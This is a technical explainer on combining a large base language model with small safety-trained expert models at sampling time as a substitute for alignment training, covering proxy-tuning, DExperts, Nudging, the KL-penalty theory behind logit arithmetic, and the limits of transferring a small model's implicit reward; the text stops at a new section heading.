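# Combining Language Models at Sampling Time as a Substitute for Alignment Training

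## How several language models are combined while text is sampled

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. The pieces, or tokens, are words and fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For every token $v$ in the vocabulary the model computes a score, the logit $z(v)$, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

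$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z(v)}}{\sum_u e^{z(u)}}$$

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. A sampling program then draws one token at random from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a special token that marks the end. Many experiments instead use greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token every time. Because of the exponential, adding two models' logits amounts to multiplying their probabilities, and adding one constant to all the logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

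*An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) describes the two stages in which developers usually build a chat assistant. In pre-training, the model learns to predict a very large and diverse body of text. The resulting base model has broad knowledge, but it continues text rather than answering requests, and it will continue hateful text as readily as any other. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a much smaller, curated set of examples, which changes its weights (the numbers inside the network). Alignment training is fine-tuning meant to make the model helpful and safe.

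In *Nudging*, Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) measured how much alignment training changes a model's choice of tokens. They had aligned models write answers, then computed what the matching base model would have predicted at each position from the same preceding words. They counted a position as alignment-related if the aligned model's first choice ranked below third in the base model's list. Few positions met this test. Over 80% of those that did were among the 11% of all positions where the base model's top probability was under 0.5. Small and large aligned models tended to favour similar tokens at the alignment-related positions, though this varied a lot. The large model's first choice was among the small model's top three at 87.6% of these positions for Gemma 2 on maths problems, and at 38.0% for OLMo. "Alignment" in that study mostly means following instructions, and refusing dangerous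 requests is only a small part of it.

If alignment training affects few tokens, and a small model learns roughly the same changes as a large one, then perhaps the large model doesn't need that training. The proposal under study leaves the large base model's weights unchanged and runs a small safety-trained model (the safety expert) beside it. The sampling program combines the two models' probabilities before drawing each token.

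Combining models can change the text substantially. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) gave the base model Llama 2 13B a word problem about selling duck eggs. The model alone produced only a wrong answer, $16, but when steered by a small chat model it worked through the steps to the correct answer, $18. Given a list of hateful statements about disabled people, the base model added another, while the steered model produced a refusal. In *ALIGNBEAM*, a more recent version of the proposal, Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) conclude that safety alignment "can be loaned at inference time" (while the model is in use) from a separately maintained model.

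### Four ways to combine the models

Suppose a user has sent a harmful request and the model is about to reply. For simplicity, let the vocabulary have three tokens: "Sure", which opens a compliant answer; "Sorry", which opens a refusal; and "Well", which could open either. Let $P$ be the base model's next-token probabilities, $P^+$ the safety expert's, and $P^-$ those of an anti-expert, the expert's untrained or unsafe counterpart. All three depend on the text so far. $Z$ is whatever number makes the resulting probabilities sum to one.

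| | Sure | Sorry | Well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Safety expert | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Anti-expert | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sum mixture, equal weights | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Plain product | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Log-ratio form, weight 1 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.17 |

The sum mixture is a weighted average, with a mixing weight $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$P_{\text{sum}}(v) = (1-w)\,P(v) + w\,P^+(v)$$

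With $w = 0.5$, the probability of "Sure" is $0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.05 = 0.375$. A token stays fairly likely in the sum if either model favours it.

A product of experts multiplies the probabilities instead, each raised to a weight:

$$P_{\text{prod}}(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P(v)^{a}\,P^+(v)^{b}$$

The plain product sets both weights to 1, so a token needs support from both models. The three products are 0.035, 0.085 and 0.020, and dividing by their total of 0.14 gives the row in the table. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) places the sum and the product in one family of averages, but requires the weights to add up to one. With weights of one half each, the example gives 0.30, 0.47 and 0.23, which is noticeably flatter than the plain product. Different papers may therefore use "the product" for different formulas.

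The log-ratio form brings in the anti-expert. In logits, with $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ for the three models,

$$P_{\text{ratio}} = \text{softmax}\big(z + w\,(z^+ - z^-)\big), \quad\text{or}\quad P_{\text{ratio}}(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P(v)\left(\frac{P^+(v)}{P^-(v)}\right)^{w}$$

The ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's is 0.05/0.60, or 1/12, for "Sure", 4.25 for "Sorry" and 1/2 for "Well". Multiplying the base probabilities by these ratios gives 0.058, 0.425 and 0.100, which rescale to 0.10, 0.73 and 0.17. Raising $w$ to 2 squares the ratios and increases the probability of "Sorry" to 0.97.

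Dividing one small model's probabilities by the other's cancels whatever the two models have in common. A small model may give a token low probability merely because it is small and has learned less. The plain product carries this error into the result, while the log-ratio form removes it as long as the small model without fine-tuning makes the same error. If the expert and anti-expert were identical, the log-ratio form would return the base model unchanged. The ratio keeps only the change that fine-tuning made. Mitchell and colleagues derive the same formula from the mathematics of fine-tuning.

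Switching is the fourth form. Nothing gets averaged or multiplied; a rule decides which model supplies the next token:

$$P_{\text{switch}}(v) = \begin{cases} P(v) & \text{if the rule selects the base model} \\ P^+(v) & \text{if it selects the expert} \end{cases}$$

The simplest rule is a coin flip, and it turns out to be the sum mixture in disguise. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, prove that picking one model at random for each token, with the mixing weights as odds, gives exactly the same token probabilities as averaging. In the example, a fair coin yields "Sure" with probability 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.05, the same 0.375. (This holds for random sampling. Under greedy decoding the coin would produce "Sure" half the time, while the averaged distribution would always produce "Sorry".)

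Other rules depend on the probabilities. In Nudging, the base model writes until its top probability falls below a threshold, and the small aligned model then supplies one word. Fei and colleagues set the threshold at 0.3 or 0.4 in their main experiments. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) keeps the threshold but replaces the handover with a sum mixture, whose weight rises with the expert's top probability relative to the base model's.

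Neither rule would change the output in the example. The base model's top probability is 0.70, well above 0.4, so "Sure" is kept and the harmful answer begins. With a threshold of 0.8, the expert would have influenced this token. These rules measure how spread out the base model's probabilities are, which is a reasonable guide to where alignment training changes the predictions on average. They don't measure whether a continuation is harmful, and a base model can be quite certain about a harmful one.

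### From Hinton to proxy-tuning

Long before chatbots, *Products of Experts* (Hinton, 1999) proposed multiplying several probability models, or "experts", and rescaling the result, so that each could specialise in one constraint. One expert might test whether a sentence's tenses agree and another whether its subject and verb agree in number, and only sentences that pass both tests keep a high probability. Averaging cannot do this, because mixing "always makes distributions vaguer". Statisticians had already studied weighted averages of log-probabilities, called logarithmic opinion pools, and Hinton did not claim the combination rule as new. His contribution was to train the experts together.

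Hinton (2002) pointed out in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* that it is hard to generate samples from the combined model, and recommended products for perceptual systems, where "generation is unnecessary". Text generation requires sampling, so practical systems multiply the models' probabilities and rescale them at every token, where $Z$ is only a sum over the vocabulary. The resulting distribution over texts differs from the one that a product of whole-text probabilities would define.

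In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) applied Hinton's product of experts to language models and added an anti-expert. They used GPT-2 Large as the base model and set the weight $w$ to 2. They fine-tuned the expert on online comments that no annotator had marked as toxic, and the anti-expert on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic.

To keep the text fluent, DExperts first discards the tail of the base model's distribution, keeping the most probable tokens that together reach 90%, and only then applies the experts. This order matters for safety because it can remove the start of a refusal before the safety expert has any influence. In the three-token example, "Sure" and "Well" already reach 0.90, so "Sorry" is discarded. The truncation makes sense for the original purpose of DExperts, which was to produce cleaner continuations of ordinary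 sentences rather than refusals.

Proxy-tuning uses the same equation with different experts. Liu, Han and colleagues used Llama 2 7B Chat as the expert and its base version as the anti-expert, rather than models trained on toxic and non-toxic comments. They set the weight to 1 and steered base models of 13 and 70 billion parameters. Mitchell and colleagues had applied the equation to the same model family a few months earlier, mainly to find out which abilities come from each stage of training. The log-ratio can also make very unlikely tokens likely. In one proxy-tuning experiment, the small expert had learned to put four hash marks before each final answer, a format the base model had not been trained on, and over 99.7% of the combined outputs followed it.

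### What each form requires

All four forms need a way to extend a half-finished reply, because each token may come from a different model or from several models' combined probabilities. Random switching otherwise needs only a sampled token from the randomly chosen model. Threshold switching also needs the base model's top probability. The sum, the product and the log-ratio need probabilities for every candidate token, ideally for the whole vocabulary.

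Anyone who runs the base model on their own hardware has all of this, but customers of a commercial interface mostly do not. In 2021, Liu, Sap and colleagues could see only the top 100 log-probabilities of GPT-3 Ada, which was enough to reduce the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries from 0.515 to 0.111. By the time of proxy-tuning, GPT-3.5 returned only the top five and could not continue a partial reply, so the experiment was limited to multiple-choice questions with a one-token answer. Accuracy on these rose from 54.2% to 56.5%.

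Providers still give limited access to log-probabilities. An appendix to *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists a documented maximum of 20 per token for OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and according to *LLMbench* (2026), Anthropic's public interface returned none. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) covers more models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Of the 710 model endpoints that responded, 164 returned log-probabilities, with at most 20 per token.

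The effect of a cap of 20 depends on which tokens matter. In *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a model gives a yes-or-no verdict, and the cap changes the results by less than one part in a thousand because both words are at the top of the list. The cap can be a bigger problem for refusals. In a simulation in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), only 2–3% of a list of refusal-related tokens appeared in the top 20. That figure somewhat overstates the problem, since one visible refusal token may be enough. But if "Sorry" ranks twenty-first, a product or log-ratio cannot raise it without a guess at its base probability. A sum is less affected, because the missing probability is small and the expert's share is still added.

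The second requirement is a common vocabulary. Logit arithmetic makes sense only if token number 5,000 is the same piece of text in every model. Proxy-tuning therefore requires a shared vocabulary, though the models may come from different families. Several bridges now exist for models that lack one:

- Chawla and colleagues take the safety model's 50 most probable tokens, turn each into text and re-encode it with the base model's tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Where the result is a single token, they average the two probabilities. Across model families, about 12% of the tokens split into several pieces, and the default version drops them. Only the safety model's candidates enter the average, the reverse of the DExperts truncation.
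- Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, convert each model's token probabilities into probabilities for the next byte, the small unit in which computers store text. Every model then has the same vocabulary, and both sums and log-ratios work. They steered Llama 3.1 8B with a pair of OLMo 2 models of one billion parameters. Generating byte by byte is slower.
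- Nudging hands over whole words as plain text, so the question hardly arises.

*When to Ensemble* (2025) warns that with any bridge between vocabularies, mismatched tokens can destabilise the combined output, and that aligning vocabularies at every step takes time.

Combining models also takes more compute. A sum or product of two models requires two model runs per token, and the log-ratio form requires three, one large and two small. Mitchell and colleagues note that if the base model is much larger than its helpers, the total compute approaches that of the base model alone. Putting each model on its own device helps less than one might expect, because the devices must exchange results at every token. Fu and colleagues' coin flip runs only one model per token and was 1.78 to 2.68 times faster than explicit averaging.

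Nudging changed only about 10% of tokens and added roughly 15% to the running time when the system stored its earlier computations. ALIGNBEAM mixes only the first few tokens, usually six, and the base model then generates the rest alone. Its fastest setting still takes about twice as long as the base model. The default setting, which generates three complete answers and has another small model pick the safest, takes about five times as long.

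## Theory: when a weighted product equals a fine-tuned model

Adding and subtracting logits in the log-ratio form has a theoretical justification, because under certain conditions it gives exactly the probabilities of a fine-tuned model. The argument starts from a mathematical description of fine-tuning and applies to complete replies rather than single tokens.

### The best model under a KL penalty

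Many alignment methods use a reward, a number $r(y)$ that scores a complete reply $y$ to a given prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers ask people which of two replies they prefer, train a reward model to predict the answers, and then adjust the language model so that its replies score well. A model trained on reward alone can drift into strange text that scores highly and reads badly. Developers therefore also penalise distance from a reference model, usually the one they started from. They measure the distance by KL divergence:

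$$\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y Q(y)\,\log\frac{Q(y)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

This is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes the number. For one fixed prompt, the aim is to find the distribution $Q$ over replies that maximises

$$\sum_y Q(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the solution as follows.

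1. Divide by $-\beta$, which turns the maximum into a minimum. The quantity to minimise is $\sum_y Q(y)\left[\log\frac{Q(y)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]$.
2. Write $r(y)/\beta$ as the logarithm of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and merge the two logarithms: $\sum_y Q(y)\log\frac{Q(y)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$.
3. The denominator does not sum to one over all replies. Call its total $Z$ and let $P^*(y)$ be the denominator divided by $Z$. The expression becomes $\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P^*) - \log Z$.
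4. $Z$ does not depend on $Q$, so only the KL term can shrink. Its lowest value is zero, and it reaches zero only at $Q = P^*$.

The best model is therefore the reference model multiplied by an exponential of the reward and rescaled:

$$P^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible replies, a harmful answer with reference probability 0.9 and a refusal with probability 0.1. The reward is 0 for the answer and 1 for the refusal. With $\beta = 0.5$, the refusal's term is $0.1 \times e^2 = 0.74$ and the answer's is 0.9, so the best model refuses 45% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.25 raises the refusal rate to 86%, and lowering it to 0.1 raises the rate to 99.96%.

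*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) traces the formula to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets it as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence. The formula is also a product of experts. An unweighted product of a base model and a safety expert is the optimum for $\beta = 1$ and the reward $\log P^+(y)$. This reward is peculiar because it favours any text to which the small expert assigns high probability, including phrases that are merely common.

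All of this assumes that $Q$ can be any distribution, but real training adjusts a network's weights in small steps and may stop well short of the optimum. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) estimated the highest reward attainable at each KL distance and compared real methods with this limit on a safety dataset and a summarisation dataset. The reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and GRPO both fell substantially short. Best-of-N, which draws N replies and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the limit without changing any weights.

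### Every fine-tuned model has an implicit reward

The formula can also be solved for the reward:

$$r(y) = \beta\,\log\frac{P^*(y)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

The last term is the same for every reply to the prompt. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward doesn't change the trained model, because it multiplies the product for every reply by $e^{c/\beta}$, which the rescaling removes. Apart from the last term, the reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the trained model to its reference. Rafailov and colleagues used this to train models on people's preferences without building a separate reward model. They assumed that the chance of a person preferring one reply to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so the unknown $\log Z$ cancels.

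Mitchell and colleagues extended the idea to models that nobody trained with a reward. Take any fine-tuned model $P_{\text{ft}}$ and its own base model $P_{\text{base}}$, set $\beta$ to 1, and define the reward as the log-ratio:

$$r_{\text{ft}}(y) = \log\frac{P_{\text{ft}}(y)}{P_{\text{base}}(y)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad P_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{r_{\text{ft}}(y)} = P_{\text{ft}}(y)$$

The result sums to one, so $Z = 1$. The fine-tuned model is therefore the exact optimum for this implicit reward, whatever method the developers used to train it. This holds even for Vicuna and Falcon, two of the three model families in the emulated fine-tuning experiments, which were fine-tuned only on example dialogues. In the three-token example from the previous section, the implicit rewards are −2.48 for "Sure", 1.45 for "Sorry" and −0.69 for "Well".

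The base model must give nonzero probability to everything the fine-tuned model can generate, or the ratio is undefined. Softmax guarantees this, unless the program first truncates the base model's distribution, as DExperts does. *Portable Reward Tuning* (Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) adds that once the free constant is fixed, fine-tuned models and rewards correspond one to one. It uses this to train the reward as a single network, so the method needs only one model besides the base instead of two.

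The identity holds for every pair of models, so it can't be evidence that the reward is good. A model fine-tuned to write threats maximises its own implicit reward equally well. The identity is useful because it splits a fine-tuned model into its base model and a factor for what fine-tuning changed, and that factor can then multiply a different base model.

### Changing the strength of training afterwards

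Developers rarely know the best $\beta$ in advance, and trying another value means another training run. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, proved that, for ideal training, one run contains all the others. Let $P_\beta$ be the optimum at strength $\beta$. Training at strength $\beta/\lambda$ would have produced

$$P_{\beta/\lambda}(y) \;\propto\; P_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)/\beta} \;=\; P_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(e^{r(y)/\beta}\right)^{\lambda}$$

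where $\propto$ means "equal after rescaling". By the formula for the optimum, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ equals $Z\,P_\beta(y)/P_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Substituting this brings in a factor $Z^\lambda$, which is the same for every reply and drops out. What remains contains no reward at all:

$$P_{\beta/\lambda}(y) \;\propto\; P_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\lambda}\,P_\beta(y)^{\lambda}$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives the reference model, and setting it to 1 gives the aligned model. A value of 0.5 corresponds to training with twice the penalty, and a value of 2 to training with half of it.

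The two-reply example confirms this. At $\beta = 0.5$ the model refuses with probability 0.451 and answers with probability 0.549. Dividing these by the reference probabilities, 0.1 and 0.9, gives ratios of 4.51 and 0.61. Squaring the ratios, multiplying them by the reference probabilities and rescaling to sum to 1 gives a refusal rate of 86%, the same as direct optimisation at $\beta = 0.25$.

Doubling the mixing weight has the same effect as halving the penalty that kept the model near its reference, and it carries the same risk. Reward models are imperfect, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gap between aligning to an imperfect reward and aligning to the ideal one widens as the errors grow and as the penalty shrinks. A large weight amplifies the safety expert's mistakes along with everything else it learned.

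The same algebra covers several rewards at once. If separate runs from one reference model produced $P_1$ for helpfulness and $P_2$ for harmlessness, weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ give

$$P(y) \;\propto\; P_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-\lambda_1-\lambda_2}\,P_1(y)^{\lambda_1}\,P_2(y)^{\lambda_2}$$

When both weights are 1, the reference model has an exponent of −1. Each aligned model includes the reference model as a factor, so the product of the two includes it twice, and the negative exponent removes the extra factor.

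The link between $\lambda$ and $\beta$ holds only to the extent that training reached the optimum for a KL penalty. GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each reply relative to others sampled for the same prompt, is not designed to reach that optimum. According to *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025), its stable end point combines the reward and the reference model by a different nonlinear rule. Mixing a GRPO-trained model with its base at $\lambda = 2$ still gives the optimum for twice the implicit reward, but not the model that GRPO would have produced with half the penalty.

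### Whole texts and single tokens

The derivations so far rescale the weighted product once, over all possible replies. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ texts of only ten tokens, so no program can sum over all of them. Practical systems instead rescale at every token. How much this changes the result depends on the base model and the weight.

| Base model in the mixture | Weight | Product over whole texts | Product rescaled at every token |
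|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's own base | 1 | Exactly the fine-tuned model | Exactly the fine-tuned model |
| The expert's own base | Neither 0 nor 1 | The ideal model for strength β/λ | An approximation of it |
| A different or larger base | 1 | The fine-tuned large model, if the reward transfers | An approximation, even if the reward transfers |

When the base model is the one the expert was fine-tuned from and the weight is 1, the base probability cancels at every position. After any text so far $h$, the formula gives $P_{\text{base}}(v \mid h)\cdot P_{\text{ft}}(v \mid h)/P_{\text{base}}(v \mid h) = P_{\text{ft}}(v \mid h)$, which already sums to one. Multiplying these probabilities along the text gives the fine-tuned model's probability for the whole text. The result is exact but has no practical use, because it takes three model runs to reproduce a model that is already available.

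With any other weight, the next token of the whole-text product depends on what could follow it. Let $u$ stand for a possible continuation after token $v$. Summing the whole-text product over all continuations gives

$$P(v \mid h) \;\propto\; P_{\text{ref}}(v \mid h)^{1-\lambda}\,P_{\text{ft}}(v \mid h)^{\lambda}\;F(v)$$

$$F(v) = \sum_u P_{\text{ref}}(u \mid h,v)^{1-\lambda}\,P_{\text{ft}}(u \mid h,v)^{\lambda}$$

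The token-by-token product leaves out $F(v)$. At $\lambda = 1$, the sum is the fine-tuned model's total probability, so $F$ equals 1 for every token and omitting it changes nothing. For $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, $F$ is at most 1 and falls as the two models disagree more about what comes next. For $\lambda$ above 1, $F$ rises with disagreement, so the whole-text product gives more weight to tokens after which the models disagree.

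A small example with $\lambda = 2$ illustrates the size of the difference. Suppose both models open with "Sorry" or "Well", each half the time. "Sorry" always leads to the same refusal. After "Well", the reference model gives the harmful answer with probability 0.9 and a warning with probability 0.1, while the aligned model gives each with probability 0.5. For "Sorry", $F = 1$. For "Well", $F = 0.5^2/0.9 + 0.5^2/0.1 = 2.78$. The whole-text product therefore opens with "Well" 74% of the time, and the token-by-token product 50% of the time. After "Well", both products give the warning with probability 0.9. The harmful answer therefore appears in 7.4% of whole-text samples and 5% of token-by-token samples. The token-by-token approximation is safer in this example, but some other probabilities would make it less safe.

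The same missing factor appears in related problems. *Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts* (2026) derives it for sampling with a reward and calls it a "future correction". Without this correction, token-by-token sampling is exact only at the last token, but computing the correction is as hard as computing $Z$. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) considers a single model raised to a power. There, the token-level rule is correct only if the factor is the same for all candidate tokens.

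Multiplying two similar models nearly squares one of them, so results about powers of a single model are relevant to the plain product. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that raising whole-text probabilities to a power above 1 favours tokens with more predictable continuations. Rescaling token by token does not produce this effect, because the effect depends on text the program has not yet generated.

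### A larger base and the transfer assumption

The proposal to replace alignment training needs a base model that nobody has aligned. It multiplies the large base $P_L$ by the implicit reward of a small pair:

$$P(y) \;\propto\; P_L(y)\,e^{r_S(y)}, \qquad r_S(y) = \log\frac{P^+(y)}{P^-(y)}$$

Over whole texts, this is by construction the exact optimum for the small pair's reward with the large base as reference model. Calling it an emulation of fine-tuning the large model requires a further assumption, that the large model, if fine-tuned in the same way, would have the same log-ratio to its own base as the small pair does, apart from a constant for each prompt. Hayase and colleagues state the same assumption for single tokens, using the small pair's difference in logits in place of the large model's unknown one.

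It is easy to see what an error does. Let $r_L(y)$ be the log-ratio that fine-tuning the large model would have produced, and let $d(y) = r_S(y) - r_L(y)$ be the mistake. Then

$$P_L(y)\,e^{r_S(y)} = P_L(y)\,e^{r_L(y)}\,e^{d(y)} = P_L^{\text{ft}}(y)\,e^{d(y)}$$

The combined model is the fine-tuned large model multiplied by the exponential of the error $d$, then rescaled. Rescaling removes $d$ if it is constant, but if $d$ varies between replies, it distorts their probabilities. Errors also add up over the length of a text. If the small pair's log-probability difference is 0.05 too high per token for a certain kind of reply, the total error over 100 tokens is 5, which makes such replies $e^5 \approx 148$ times too likely relative to replies without the error.

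The assumption could fail if, for example, the large model has learned something that the small one has not. A request may name a dangerous chemical by an obscure synonym. If the small expert hasn't learned that synonym, fine-tuning is unlikely to make it refuse, so its log-ratio stays near zero and the large base model answers as it would have without the expert. The same fine-tuning applied to the large model might have taught it to refuse, because it has learned what the synonym refers to.

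The log-ratio may also reward superficial features of the wording. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit rewards with explicit ones, in which an added output layer computes the score from the model's internal state. The two kinds can share the same data, loss function and underlying language model. The implicit ones generalised worse, especially on text unlike their training data, mainly because they relied more on superficial cues in individual tokens. A large base model phrases things differently from a small one, so a reward that depends on wording is unlikely to carry over from the small model to the large one.

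The weighted product is also unreliable for rare tokens. If the expert gives a token a probability of one in a million and the anti-expert one in a hundred million, the ratio is 100, although neither model has learned much about the token. If the token is plausible under the large base model, the product will then multiply its probability by 100. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) ran into this problem when using raw log-ratios as reward scores, and weighted each log-ratio by the models' probabilities so that unlikely tokens count for less.

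Chijiwa and colleagues prove a theorem about exchanging one base for another. If the KL divergence from the old base to the new one is at most $\varepsilon$, the two resulting models differ by at most a multiple of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, provided the largest value of $e^{r}$ is not too far above its average. This bound is useful for a minor update of the same model, but it is of limited help for the present proposal. People choose a large base because it differs from the small one, and the theorem bounds the distance to the small fine-tuned model rather than to a fine-tuned large one. The condition on $e^{r}$ can also fail. For an implicit reward the average of $e^{r}$ is 1, so the bound depends on its largest value, which can be enormous when fine-tuning teaches an entirely new behavior.

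The most direct test of the assumption comes from mathematics rather than safety. *Proxy OPD* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning on maths problems. It then took 2,048 answers written by the large base model and measured how much training had changed each token's log-probability in each model. The median correlation between the two models' changes was 0.637, which corresponds to about 41% of the variance. The rank correlation was only 0.319, which suggests that the models agree mainly on the few tokens that training changed most. Subtracting the small base model's probabilities (the anti-expert) improved both correlations, which were 0.465 and 0.287 respectively with the small expert's probabilities alone.

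These figures cover only the tokens that the large model wrote, and the comparison run was noisy. Still, they suggest that the transfer assumption is useful but not exactly true. Fu, Wu and colleagues then trained the large model towards the small pair's log-ratio, with a coefficient that acts as an inverse mixing weight. Fitted curves put the best weight near 0.93 for a 4-billion-parameter pair and near 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter pair. The smaller pair worked best at a weight well below the 1 that plain emulated fine-tuning always uses.

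A weighted product that does not exactly match the large model's own training can still perform as well or better. A log-ratio from an older 7-billion-parameter model with extensive maths training raised the large model's average maths score to 52.5, while the large model's own reinforcement learning run reached 44.5. For safety, too, the result depends in practice on whether the borrowed reward is good on the text that the large model writes, which has to be tested by experiment.

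### Free weights, calibration and correlated errors

If the right weight depends on the pair, one can fit it to data. A logarithmic opinion pool, the statisticians' name for a weighted product, usually has non-negative weights that add up to one. Wang and colleagues drop both conditions and call the result a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool:

$$P_\omega(y) \;\propto\; \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i(y)^{\omega_i}$$

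The factors can be language models or exponentials of reward models, and the formulas above are all special cases. Realignment has weights $1-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, and the log-ratio form has 1, $w$ and $-w$. Both sets add up to one, so if all the models agreed, the pool would equal their common distribution. The weights of the plain product add up to two, so two identical models would give the square of their distribution, which is more concentrated than the original, hence the "sharpening" in the name.

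To choose the weights, Wang and colleagues use one of the models to generate candidate answers to each calibration prompt. They score every candidate with all the models and with a trusted measure of quality, such as a check against the known solution. All weights start at 1. At each step, the program computes how likely the pool would be to select each candidate, averages the trusted scores using those probabilities, and moves the weights in the direction that raises the average. This is quick because the candidates stay the same and there is only one weight to learn per model. In use, the system again draws complete answers from one model and selects among them using the pool's weights. It therefore approximates the whole-text product, with an error (in KL divergence) that shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of candidates.

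The experiments used 200 calibration questions and a pool of four small models. On school maths problems, accuracy rose from 43.7% to 60.1% when the weakest model, Gemma 3 1B, wrote the candidates, but only from 81.5% to 83.9% when the strongest, Phi-3.5-mini, wrote them. Phi-3.5-mini alone did much better than the whole pool choosing among Gemma's answers. Some fitted weights were negative. In a separate test on multiple-choice science questions with an artificial reward model, the best weight for the reward turned negative once its accuracy fell below about 40%, since a reward that is reliably wrong still carries information. Wang and colleagues did not test safety, where the trusted scores would have to come from people or a classifier rather than an answer key.

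How much can additional experts contribute? Wang and colleagues answer this for yes-or-no questions. Let $L_i$ be the logarithm of the odds that model $i$ gives to the correct answer, so a positive value means that the model favours the truth. Assume that over many questions these values follow a joint normal distribution, that each has mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$, and that any two have correlation $\eta$. By symmetry, equal weights are best. The sum of $m$ values has mean $m$ and variance $m\sigma^2(1+\eta(m-1))$, and the squared mean divided by the variance is

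$$\frac{m^2}{m\,\sigma^2\,(1+\eta(m-1))} = \frac{m}{\sigma^2\,(1+\eta(m-1))}$$

If the pool always outputs its most probable answer, its accuracy is $\Phi$ of the square root of this number, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For four experts with independent errors ($\eta = 0$), the formula gives $4/\sigma^2$. With $\eta = 0.5$ it gives $4/(2.5\,\sigma^2) = 1.6/\sigma^2$, so the four are as accurate as 1.6 independent ones. The accuracies below are for $\sigma = 1$.

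| Experts | Correlation of errors | Worth in independent experts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 84.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 97.7% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 89.7% |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 2 | 92.1% |

At a correlation of 0.5, any number of experts is worth at most two independent ones. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that averaging $n$ reward models brings the aligned model's reward towards the ideal at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. That rate cannot continue if the reward models share a mistake, because averaging does not remove it. Language models trained on much the same web text are likely to share some mistakes. Random sampling also reduces accuracy. Four independent experts with weights of 1 reach about 94% accuracy if the program draws the answer at random from the pool, and approach 97.7% only as the weights grow without limit.

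Correlation can also help if weights may be negative. The best weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, where $\mu$ lists the models' means and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of their variances and covariances. Suppose an expert has mean 1 and an anti-expert has mean 0, so the anti-expert by itself gives no information about the right answer. If both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the best weights are in the ratio 1 to −0.8, and accuracy rises from 84.1% for the expert alone to 95.2%. The whole gain comes from cancelling shared errors, as in the log-ratio form. If the errors were uncorrelated, the anti-expert's best weight would be zero.

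However, estimating the covariances from data is error-prone. When Wang and colleagues set the weights by this formula instead of by calibration, two of the four pools came within a percentage point of the calibrated accuracy. With Gemma as the generator, the formula gave 43.4% accuracy, slightly worse than Gemma alone, because the models' scores were so nearly redundant that inverting the covariance matrix mostly amplified noise.

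## Theory: what each way of combining models guarantees about unsafe outputs

A combined model can be safe without matching any fine-tuned model, as long as it rarely writes something harmful. For a fixed prompt, each model is a probability distribution over complete replies. A model's risk is the total probability it assigns to the set $U$ of unsafe replies, which for the base model $P$ is $P(U) = \sum_{y \in U} P(y)$. The results below hold for every choice of $U$, so they don't require defining safety in advance. The running example assumes a prompt on which $P$ has a risk of 10% and the safety expert $P^+$ has a risk of 0.1%.

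### Averaging and veto

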